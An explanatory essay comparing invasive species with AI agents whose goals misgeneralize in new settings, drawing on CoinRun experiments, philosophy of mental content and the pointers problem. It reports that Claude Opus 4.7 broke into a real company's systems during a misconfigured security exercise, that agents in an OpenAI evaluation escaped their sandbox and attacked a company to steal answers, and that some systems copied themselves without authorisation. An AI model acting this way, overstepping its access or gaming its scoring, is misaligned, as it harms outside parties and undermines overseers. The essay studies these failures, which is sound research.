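# How goals set for one environment play out in another: invasive species and AI agents

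## The question and the terms it needs

A goal or a biological trait takes shape in a particular environment and comes to rely on what that environment supplies. Invasion biology studies what happens when people move a species out of the environment in which it evolved. AI safety research has a similar concern about AI agents, which *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines as systems able to perceive and act on an environment "in a goal-directed and autonomous way". An agent built or instructed for one environment may end up acting in another. In both fields, the puzzling cases are those in which nothing inside the organism or program has broken and it behaves much as it did before, but it now causes new damage.

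The cane toad, native to Central and South America, carries a strong poison in its skin. Predators that evolved alongside the toad mostly avoid it or tolerate the poison, so at home the poison works as a deterrent. Australian sugar growers imported the toad in the 1930s to eat beetles. DiscoPosse's *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026), a blog post with a lesson for software buyers, says the toads mostly ignored the beetles and poisoned the native snakes, birds and mammals that tried to eat them.

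The AI case dates from 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was running capture-the-flag exercises. In these security tests, an agent must retrieve hidden data from a target machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. SecurityBrief reports that in one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website domain. Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach the simulated target and then moved into the real company's systems, so an order that would have been harmless in a closed simulation led to a real break-in.

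How much do these two events have in common? If the similarity is more than superficial, a century of records on introduced species might help people predict what agents will do in places nobody prepared them for. Otherwise, the records will mislead people. Answering the question requires a few terms that apply to both events.

### Settings, referents and cues

The *intended setting* of a goal is the environment for which someone wrote it, or in which training or natural selection shaped it. For an organism, the term means the conditions under which its ancestors evolved, and doesn't imply that anyone intended them. A *new setting* is an environment the system reaches that differs from the intended one in a way that matters to the goal.

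That last condition distinguishes a new setting from the broader machine-learning notion of *distribution shift*. Training selects a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, for its high average score on situations drawn from some probability distribution P. In use, the situations come from another distribution, Q. A high average score under P is evidence of a high average score under Q only to the extent that the two distributions match in whatever affects the score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a person and an AI system that both learn to recognise faces in Japan and then meet faces in the US, the Netherlands or Kenya. The distribution has shifted, but if the system still recognises people correctly in Kenya, the shift has made no difference to the goal, and Kenya does not count as a new setting.

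A system can also end up in a new setting without moving, when its surroundings change. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety mentions the human appetite for sugar and fat, which makes people prone to obesity now that food is plentiful. Sweetness here is a *cue*, a signal that a system responds to because it accompanied something important in the intended setting. Sweetness still accompanies energy, but energy is no longer scarce.

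The *referent* of a goal or instruction is the thing in the world it is about. In the capture-the-flag exercise, the referent was a simulated machine belonging to an invented company, and the company's name was a cue to that machine. On the open internet, the same name led to something else.

### Three kinds of failure

The phrase "failed outside its training environment" covers at least three kinds of AI failure that call for different remedies, though people often use it as if there were only one.

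A system may simply lose its competence in a new environment. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) put simulated predators, trained where prey had a birth rate of 0.006, into a world where the rate was 0.01. Predators that could go on learning adjusted. When the researchers switched learning off, the predators kept the policy that had been best in the old world. The prey multiplied until they filled the empty space on the map, and the predators starved because they could no longer gather into the groups they needed for hunting.

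A system may also satisfy an objective that was flawed as written. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI asked agents to solve benchmark problems. The agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that another company might hold the solutions and attacked it. If a scorer counts only correct answers, a stolen answer earns as much as one the agent worked out. That flaw exists in the intended setting too, but internet access made it possible to exploit.

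The remaining kind is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Suppose engineers train a robot to deliver parcels to a building's post room, which has the only green door. They reward it correctly, only for parcels delivered to the post room. In the next building, the green door belongs to a server room. The robot steers around the people in the corridor, opens the green door and sets the parcel down among the servers. It had learned to deliver parcels to the green door rather than to the post room, and nothing in the first building could have exposed the difference.

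One can usually tell the three apart by checking how the system scores on the written objective in the new setting, and whether it still pursues some goal skilfully. The starving predators score badly and accomplish nothing. An agent that steals correct answers scores well. The robot scores zero, but it is very good at reaching green doors.

The opening cases fit this scheme awkwardly. Claude Opus 4.7 kept its skills, and "retrieve the flag" was not obviously a defective objective. Whether the model was pursuing a wrong goal depends partly on what it thought the real company was. The toad fits even less well, because all three failures are defined by what a system's designers wanted, and a toad has no designers. Judged by the toad's own reproduction, the move to Australia was a great success. The sugar growers had a purpose for the toad, but its poison had no part in that purpose.

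### A trait and a goal

One objection to the whole comparison is that a toxin is a trait, not a goal. The toad does not aim its poison at anything, while an agent told to break into a company has a goal, at least in the sense that somebody wrote one down for it.

The objection is correct, and it limits the comparison to a point about function. On a common account in the philosophy of biology, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection kept it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is pumping, because ancestors whose hearts pumped better left more offspring. Training is similar in that it keeps the dispositions that earned reward in the training situations. Both processes sort variants by their effects in one setting, and effects elsewhere play no part. Predators with no history of toads, for example, played no part in the selection of the toad's poison.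 In this functional sense, both the poison and an agent's trained habits are fitted to a setting, and both can depend on features of it that were always present during selection or training.

There are intermediate cases between a poison and a plan. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability that treats AI agents as already goal-directed, discusses *E. coli*, a bacterium that tumbles towards nutrients and away from toxins as the chemistry around it changes. A poison cannot correct its course like this. Agents go much further. The same paper observes that when the technical environment does not support a tool they need, they look for a different way to get on with the task. This is a real gap in the comparison, because a poison that meets no predator does nothing, whereas an agent that cannot reach its target looks for another way in. Claude Opus 4.7 entered the real company only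 after the simulated one had proved hard to reach.

The toad has only the traits that selection left it, while an agent has both the dispositions that training left it and an instruction that someone typed. The toad's poison is comparable only to the dispositions, because a typed instruction has an author who can say what it meant and rewrite it in a minute. *On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that "adaptation" also has different meanings in the two fields. For an organism it means an advantage in survival or reproduction, while for an AI system researchers usually look at whether the scope of its learned task has widened.

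Describing a system's goals in the functional sense does not show what it intends. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Selection produced this behaviour without the fluke intending any harm, and he argues that competition could likewise produce selfish behaviour in AI systems that do not intend it. But if a functional description fits a system equally well with and without intent, it is not evidence for either. The same training could have produced a model that sincerely believed the real company was part of the exercise, or one that knew it was not and carried on, and either could have been put in the same misconfigured test. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the model represented to itself, such as its written reasoning or its behaviour when experimenters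 change the clues. *Consciousness*, a 2025 paper on evolution, draws a related distinction among organisms between living, living-conscious and living-conscious-rational modes of being, each with its own kind of goals. Showing that something has the most basic kind of goals does not show whether it has the others.

### The stages of an invasion

Biologists divide an invasion into stages. In *transport*, people carry a species beyond its native range, either on purpose or by accident in ballast water, timber or luggage. *Introduction* is its release or escape into the new place. In *establishment*, it forms a population that sustains itself by reproducing. In *spread*, that population expands into new territory. *Impact* is the change it causes. An invasion can stop at any stage, and only a minority of introductions end in serious harm.

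In *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) stress that some form of impact occurs at every stage of an invasion, not only the last. They use "impact" neutrally, for any measurable change in ecosystems, economies or society, good or bad. The word "invasive" is sometimes defined by harm and sometimes by spread. European Union law reserves "invasive alien species" for alien species found to threaten or harm biodiversity and related ecosystem services. Haubrock and colleagues prefer to tie "invasive" to the capacity to spread. They argue that often nobody has assessed the harm, and that even when someone has, it is hard to separate from the effects of pollution, habitat change or a warming climate.

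An *introduced species* is one that people have moved outside its native range, whether or not it does harm. An *invasive species* is an introduced species that spreads, though many laws and reports also require that it cause harm. "Invasive" does not imply hostility, and neither label implies that a species is bad in every respect. Two spinefoot fishes have turned algal forests on Mediterranean reefs into bare rock, but they also rank first in Cyprus's catch by both volume and value. The black locust tree harms native biodiversity, but it also holds soil in place and feeds bees.

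The Claude incident matches only part of this sequence. A configuration error moved the agent across a boundary, and this affected a real company. SecurityBrief does not describe a population of agents establishing itself there or spreading. By the definition that Haubrock and colleagues favour, the agent was introduced and harmful but not invasive.

### Who has made the comparison

Writers on AI have used ecological language for several years, for different purposes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) listed an "ecology" perspective among the approaches to AI governance, which focuses on a global ecosystem of interacting systems instead of a single superintelligence.

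A year later, Hendrycks gave the invasive-species version its best-known statement. He argues that natural selection needs only variation among individuals, some resemblance between successive generations, and differences in how fast variants propagate. AI systems under commercial and military competition could meet all of these conditions, and the variants that propagate best may be the deceptive or power-seeking ones. The result would be "AIs that act as an invasive species", displacing humans into second place. He wanted to forecast the character of future AI populations and to argue for countermeasures. The mechanism is selection over many generations of AI systems, so his argument does not require any system to leave the setting it was made for.

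Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry developed the evolutionary side in a 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI*, which separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in the open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite unauthorised self-copying by current systems but grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the breeder/ecosystem distinction useful but hard to apply in governance until it is turned into measurable thresholds. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, attributes to experts a phrase that does not appear in the remarks the article quotes from the researchers.

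Other work applies the mathematics of ecology to AI without discussing invasive species. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk for policymakers from models of populations and ecosystems. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts the strong Allee effect, in which a population whose members help one another may die out below a critical size and grow above it. In the model, a group of N collaborating agents grows when κp(N) > μ, where p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the average number added per existing member after a success, and μ is the fraction lost over the same period. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it for precise prediction.

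Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, comes closest to asking where such analogies stop working. He models AI farmers who trade with one another and decide how much of their beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Sharing slows expansion, so selection works against it. In this literature, "invasion" means a rare mutant entering a population, while ecologists studying toads use the word differently. Chassang also compares agents to bacteria, which pass genes for antibiotic resistance sideways on small rings of DNA, sometimes across species, much as agents could pass on tricks in text and code. Weak doses of an antibiotic select for resistance, and agents may similarly learn to get around safeguards by encountering weak ones. Because AI agents can plan ahead and bacteria cannot, Chassang compares agents to insurgents for that part of the problem.

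This work comes from a machine-learning researcher, biologists, policy analysts, physicists and an economist, and no settled research programme connects it. They share some vocabulary but have no common definition of an invasion and no agreed measurements. Most of them are interested in populations that multiply or evolve, but a single agent that carries an unchanged goal into the wrong place has more to do with another part of invasion biology. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* summarises that part in passing: when an invasion turns catastrophic, the usual reason is that the newcomer and the natives have not adapted to each other.

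## What a goal refers to when its usual object is absent

Some bacteria that live in water and mud contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals that act as a compass needle. The Earth's magnetic field aligns the cell, which then swims along the field. In the Northern Hemisphere the field slopes into the ground, so a bacterium that swims towards magnetic north also swims downward. These bacteria do best where oxygen is scarce. Kirschvink's *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* describes how, when something stirs up the mud and exposes them to oxygen-rich water, they swim rapidly towards magnetic north, and so downward.

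In the Southern Hemisphere the magnetic field slopes the other way. A northern bacterium carried there still has a working compass and swims towards magnetic north, but this now takes it up towards the oxygen. If the bacterium had a goal, in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping, was it magnetic north, down or low oxygen?

All three still exist in the Southern Hemisphere, but they no longer coincide. Whether the bacterium has lost the object of its goal therefore depends on which of the three that object was, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour at home.

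### What the compass signal is about

The philosopher Fred Dretske made these bacteria famous in his essay "Misrepresentation" (1986), which looked for the simplest natural case of a system getting something wrong. In his version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a bar magnet held near the bacteria, rather than a change of hemisphere, leads them up to their death. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake, which raises the question of what they were mistaken about.

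Mistakes are hard to explain if a signal is about whatever causes it. If a small fox causes Joan to think "cat", her thought is about cats-or-small-foxes, and she was right. Dretske's notion of *indication* has the same problem, because a state indicates a condition only if the condition actually holds, so nothing can indicate falsely. He therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions. Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. The ring still means that someone has pressed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske hoped that biological need could supply functions without anyone assigning them.

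The table lists four possible readings of the bacterium's signal and shows whether the signal is correct or mistaken under each one in three situations. The tank is an invented case. It is in the Northern Hemisphere, and a pump feeds oxygen in at the bottom while the water near the surface stays low in oxygen.

| The signal is about | Bar magnet draws a northern cell upward | Northern cell carried to the Southern Hemisphere | Tank with oxygen at the bottom |
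|---|---|---|---|
| The local magnetic field | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The Earth's magnetic north | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| Down | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| Low oxygen | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Dretske concluded that his proposal, as it stood, could not determine what the bacterium's signal is about. The magnet plausibly has the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, but it does this only by indicating the direction of the field, so selection for one was also selection for the other. Adding a light sensor would not help, because the signal could then be about "magnetic north or dim light". His remedy was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new routes to the same thing, there is no fixed list of cues that its signal could be about, so the signal must be about the thing itself. The bacterium cannot learn in this way, so its signal has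 no determinate object. However, the remedy seems to deny determinate content to any innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan starts from the user of the signal. In the bacterium, this is the machinery that propels the cell. That machinery helped the cell's ancestors survive only when the magnetic pull pointed toward low oxygen, so on her account the signal refers to the direction of low oxygen. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, paraphrases this content as "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen". The signal doesn't refer to down, because going down helped only when it led to low oxygen. On this view, shown in the bottom row of the table, the transplanted bacterium is wrong about where the oxygen is.

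Karen Neander looks at what the mechanism responds to. On her account, a sensory system can have the function of responding to something only if that thing can affect it, since selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. Oxygen and gravity do not turn the bacterium's magnet, which leaves the magnetic field. When a signal has both a near and a distant cause, Neander holds that it is about the distant one if responding to the near one was a means of responding to the distant one. She developed the account for perception in animals, but applied to the bacterium it seems to imply that the signal is about the Earth's magnetic north, detected through the field at the cell. A bacterium misled by a bar magnet is then in error, while one moved south still detects north correctly, although it dies because it swims that way.

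A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski makes Millikan's view look odd. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf about, although a present-day kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Pietroski points out that if somebody plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory. Carolyn Price defends her, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red.

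In the red flag case, Neander's theory suits predicting where the kimu will go, because it is about what their brain state responds to. To predict whether going there will do them any good, we need Millikan's account of what the response was for. A goal becomes dangerous in a new setting when what triggers the response diverges from what the response was for. We can make both predictions without deciding which of the two to call "content".

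### Can selection decide?

Jerry Fodor doubted that evolutionary history could support any of these answers. His *Against Darwinism* gives the example of a mechanism for catching flies in woods where all flies, and only flies, are "ambient black nuisances". Any process that selects a mechanism that catches flies also selects one that catches ambient black nuisances. Fodor calls selection "an extensional process", meaning that two descriptions of it are interchangeable if they are true of exactly the same things. But "selected *for* catching flies" and "selected *for* catching black nuisances" are different claims, and the history of what was eaten is the same under both. Similarly, in northern waters, every ancestor that reached low oxygen by swimming north also swam down. AI training raises the same difficulty when two goals earn equal reward in every training situation.

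*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that biologists already have to choose between such descriptions. A trait solves a problem of selection only under certain descriptions, and generalisations in foraging theory, the study of how animals search for food, depend on choosing the right one. A foraging theory stated in terms of black nuisances instead of food would not generalise to animals that eat seeds. Neander can also answer Fodor that the mechanism is not sensitive to some of the coinciding properties, and Millikan can answer that some of them do nothing to explain survival. But for the bacterium, these answers lead to different rows of the table.

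It can be unclear what a trait was selected for even when the candidates do not always occur together. The bacterium's magnet lines the cell up with the magnetic field, which takes it down, which brings it to low oxygen, which keeps it alive. Each step contributed to the trait's success, so each has some claim to be what the trait was selected for. The philosopher Karl Bergman proposes accepting that some signals have no fully determinate object, much as "bald" has no exact boundary, and argues that the same need not be true of human beliefs and desires. This seems the most reasonable position for the bacterium, but such indeterminacy would be more worrying in an AI agent with access to other people's computers.

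Applying these ideas to goals requires caution, because a goal is closer to a desire than to a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* observe that the debate has mostly concerned belief-like signals, which describe how things are. David Papineau identifies the content of a desire with the effect for which selection, or an individual's own learning, favoured it. He then faces the same problem of a chain of effects, since a desire for food leads to eating, which leads to nutrition, which leads to offspring. DeLancey counts the bacterium's magnet among the signals that, in Millikan's later terminology, both describe the world and direct action.

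### What the real bacteria do

The candidate properties do not occur together everywhere on Earth, though Fodor's argument assumes they always do. If the magnetic response exists to take cells down, bacteria native to the Southern Hemisphere ought to swim south. Blakemore, Frankel and Kalmijn (1980) found several types in southern sediments that consistently did so, and therefore swam down. They also kept northern bacteria in southern magnetic conditions and reported that the result confirmed the biological importance of swimming downward. So selection seems to have preserved downward swimming in both hemispheres, even though this means swimming toward opposite poles. This is good evidence that the response is not for finding north. It is weaker evidence on whether the response is for going down or for reaching low oxygen, because the two coincide in both hemispheres.

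The same researchers report that a single strong magnetic pulse, lasting a microsecond or two, permanently reverses a cell's magnet. A northern bacterium then swims south, which takes it upward in its home pond. The transplanted bacterium also swims upward, but its magnet is intact and only its surroundings have changed. Someone who watched only the direction of swimming could not tell the two failures apart.

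The textbook account held for about 25 years. Earlier work had put the share of north-seekers among magnetotactic bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere at over 99%. Then *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere* (Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards, 2006) reported dense south-seeking populations in Salt Pond, a small marine basin in Massachusetts. Over 90% of the cells of one unusual type, nicknamed the "barbell", swam south under the microscope, as did nearly all of a population of small rods. Other bacteria in the same water swam north.

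Such dense populations were found only once, but south-seekers appeared again the next summer. They averaged 12% of the magnetic bacteria in more oxidising water and 1.3% in less oxidising water, though the share varied greatly between samples. The barbells lived just below the oxygen-rich layer, alongside the north-seekers. Swimming south in Massachusetts should have taken them up towards oxygen, so they evidently were not using their magnets to leave.

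Simmons and colleagues doubted the laboratory test. Researchers determine which way a bacterium swims by putting it in a drop of water exposed to ordinary air. Bacteria from the boundary layer of a pond rarely, if ever, meet that much oxygen, and the drop also lacks the gradients of iron and sulphur in which they live. The cells might have chemical sensors that give opposite responses outside the range of conditions they normally encounter. If so, the barbells' behaviour on the microscope slide, a new setting for them, may be poor evidence of how they behave in the pond.

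"Low oxygen" is also too crude. Many of these bacteria grow best in a narrow chemical band, often where oxygen is running out but not quite gone, so a cell can be too deep as well as too shallow (Kopp 2008, *The identification and interpretation of fossil magnetotactic bacteria*). According to *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium*, the magnet helps by reducing a search in three dimensions to a search along one line, which fits a cell that also uses chemistry to find its layer. Neander's reason for excluding oxygen then holds for the magnet alone and may fail for the whole cell, and Millikan's "away from the oxygen" should probably become "towards the right layer". How far a real transplanted bacterium would swim towards its death is less certain than the philosophical example suggests.

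### When the model changes instead of the world

Unlike the bacterium, an agent may have a model of its environment, and may discover that the model was wrong about the thing its goal mentions. Peter de Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An *ontology* here is the agent's model of its environment, which describes the states the environment can be in and how they lead to one another. A *utility function* assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces the model, its utility function still refers to the old model's states.

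His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Although no one has moved the agent or altered the region, the agent can no longer work out from its goal what to do.

One way to avoid this problem is to define utility over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. The agent's goal would then be about the cue. De Blanc rejects this approach because people who build agents care about the outside world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate.

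Instead, he proposes to translate the utility function from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. He looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over several. The utility of a new state is then the old utility of whatever φ maps it to. De Blanc calls a second map, from O₀ to O₁, φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse.

To choose the maps, he asks each model to stand in for the other. Start in a new state, translate it to the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. In symbols, with Tˣ for the table of what action x does and A for the table of what the sensors show in each state, the procedure minimises

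Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are identical.

A robot in a small building illustrates the procedure. The robot's old model has two states, a bright workshop and a dark storeroom, and one action, going through the door, which takes the robot from either room to the other. Its utility is 1 in the storeroom and 0 in the workshop. The robot then learns that there are two dark storerooms and that the door leads from the workshop to each of them half the time, so its new model has three states.

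The map φ sends the new workshop to the old workshop, and both new storerooms to the old storeroom. φ⁻¹ sends the old workshop to the new one and divides the old storeroom equally between the new storerooms. From the new workshop, the robot translates to the old workshop, predicts that the door leads to the storeroom, and translates back to a half chance of each new storeroom, which matches the new model's prediction. From either new storeroom, the translated prediction and the new model's prediction are both the workshop. The sensors also agree, as do the checks in the other direction, so the total score is zero. No other pair of maps achieves this. The translated utility is 0 for the workshop and 1 for each storeroom.

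So the procedure gives a single answer here, but it may be the wrong one. Perhaps the owner wanted the robot in the storeroom because the spare parts are there, and only one of the two storerooms has any. The old model did not include parts, so no translation of it can recover that difference.

If the rooms are instead equally dark, the sensors show the same thing in both. Engineers replace the old two-room model with one that the robot has learned from experience, which also has two states, X and Y, and a door between them. Mapping X to the workshop and Y to the storeroom gives a score of zero, and so does the reverse mapping. The robot should stay in Y under one mapping and in X under the other. De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the state labels, so the procedure cannot break the tie. The robot might remember which room it was in when the engineers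 changed the model, but the score does not use that information.

De Blanc's own test used an agent that believes a corridor has four cells, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers a fifth cell. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It settled on several different solutions, each better than its immediate neighbours. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends and divided the new middle cell almost equally, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old inner cells. The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, as intuition suggests. But the ends are easy to match because the sensors detect them. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have given that cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about a half.

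De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He expects the old and new models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality, but this reasoning doesn't apply when an agent moves from a simulated network to the open internet. φ must also map every new state to something in the old model, since its probabilities add up to one, so it cannot show that the storeroom no longer exists. A poor best score might serve as a warning, but the method sets no threshold below which the agent should distrust the result.

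### The pointers problem

De Blanc's programmers can read the old model because they wrote it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised a harder version in which the goal refers to things in a person's model of the world. People care about things that nobody observes directly, such as whether a friend is happy. Statisticians call these *latent variables*, quantities that a model infers from what it can observe. An AI system acting on a person's values needs a pointer from its own model to whatever corresponds to the latent variables in the person's model. Nobody has written down the person's model, and it may divide up the world quite differently from the AI's.

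*The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a summary of Wentworth's argument, explains why it is not enough to let people compare possible outcomes and train the system on their preferences. The system would optimise people's *estimates* of what they value, so suffering they could not see would not count. Comparisons by better-informed people would help, but people also value things they have no way to inspect, including the inner experience of others and the welfare of beings they do not know exist.

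Sometimes a person's model of the world is wrong, and their goal refers to something that does not exist. Suppose a family puts out milk every night to keep the house spirit content. A helper with a better model knows there is no spirit. It has to decide whether to keep putting out the milk, look after the family's peace of mind instead, or tell them the spirit does not exist. Better science will not settle this, because the family never had to decide what it would want if there were no spirit.

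### What a system can do when the referent is missing

The parcel robot from the earlier example had learned to look for a green door in a building where only the post room had one. In a building with no post room, it has roughly four options.

The robot can **stop** and keep the parcel. To do this, it must detect that the post room is missing, so it needs some representation of the post room apart from the green door. Stopping is usually the easiest error to repair, but a robot that stops too readily will fail to deliver parcels whenever someone repaints a door.

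It can **ask**, but this also depends on noticing that the usual object is absent, and on finding someone who knows what the sender wanted. The pointers problem limits how much asking helps, because a receptionist who sees only a photograph of the proposed spot may approve a place that merely looks suitable.

It can **substitute the nearest match**, such as a reception desk that accepts post. The choice depends on what "nearest" means. Reception is near in function and the server room is near in appearance, while de Blanc's procedure would judge by how the rooms connect and what the sensors show. People often make such substitutions, and others often appreciate it. The risk grows with the harm a bad match can do, and a procedure that always returns a match will return a bad one when no good one exists.

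Or the system can **follow the cue** through the green door, as the kimu do with the red flag. In the textbook story, this is all the bacterium can do. A system can follow a cue without noticing that anything is missing.

Substitution and cue-following can look the same from outside. If the robot leaves the parcel among the servers, it may have judged the server room to be the best available place for post, or it may have just gone to the green door. An experimenter could test this by putting a tray marked "Post" behind a brown door, leaving the green door in place, and watching which door the robot chooses. It is similarly unclear why Claude Opus 4.7 moved from a simulated company to a real one whose domain matched the simulated company's name. The model may have taken the match as evidence that the real company was its target, or it may have followed the name without considering whether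 that company was the target.

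## How training leaves the learned goal undecided

The engineers could also have used the test with the tray and the brown door in training. If they had sometimes moved the post room behind a brown door, a robot that headed for green doors would have lost reward, and training would have corrected it. But reward-based training changes a system according to its score, and in the original building both habits scored the same on every delivery. Which habit the robot learned therefore had to depend on something other than the reward, such as which was easier to learn.

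### Two goals with one score

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this situation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a study of how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. Let U be the objective used in training and Ũ some other objective. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if both have exactly the same optimal policies in every distribution of situations used for training. The two objectives may give different numbers of points, as long as the best actions are the same under both.

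A small invented game shows what the definition covers. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and can walk to the left end, walk halfway to the right end and stop, or walk all the way to the right end. The designers' objective, U, gives 1 point for touching a coin, and touching it does not end the game. The rival objective, Ũ, gives 1 point for finishing at the right end. Each cell gives the points under U, then under Ũ.

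| Level | Where the coin is | Walk to the left end | Stop halfway to the right | Walk to the right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right end | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Halfway to the right | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Left end | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the agent trains only on level 1, the environment is ambiguous, because walking to the right end is the one best choice under both objectives. Friedl and colleagues say that Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, in some possible situation, every policy that is best by Ũ is very bad by U. Level 3 is such a situation, because the only way to satisfy Ũ there is to walk away from the coin.

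Their definition of goal misgeneralization has two conditions. The agent must score as high as possible on the objective U across the training distributions. On the new distributions, it must score as high as possible on some other objective Ũ and very poorly on U. An agent that learned to walk right on level 1 and is then placed in level 3 meets both conditions.

They go on to prove that if a training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, then the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it relies on the assumption that the method may output any optimal agent, whereas real training methods favour some solutions over others. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee that the agent has learned the right goal, but it does not establish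 how likely the wrong one is.

In level 2, stopping halfway is optimal if the goal is the coin but not if the goal is the right end, so the two goals no longer have the same optimal policies. Adding level 2 to the training therefore removes the ambiguity as Friedl and colleagues define it. But an agent that always walks right still loses nothing, because it picks up the coin on its way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided test that catches this. It calls Ũ a *proxy goal*, and a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Levels 1 and 2 are both non-distinguishing, and the agent is penalised for ignoring the coin only in level 3.

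Training can leave the learned goal undecided even when all the feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. It may learn to predict whether code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find, which the engineer cannot label reliably. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, a model that predicts the engineer's labels gets more reward than one that predicts whether the code works.

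### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments designed to produce this failure. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. All 100,000 training levels had the coin at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

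An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with chance. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and found that theirs missed the visible coin slightly less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random. Better survival among monsters and lava could explain that gap. The coin therefore attracted these agents weakly, if at all.

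"The end of the level" is ambiguous, because the agent might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 runs that reached it. But the part of the agent that estimated future reward, which was separate from the part that chose actions, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Training with a coin that never moved had thus taught one part to move right and the other to value being at the wall, without teaching either to value the coin.

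The claim that such an agent has a goal needs some justification, since a broken program may also run to the right. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: it was heading for a particular place, or it was following a fixed table of reactions to whatever lay in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed on a grid. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.067 for a policy that wandered at random once it started from an unfamiliar square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they had to judge by the agent's behaviour.

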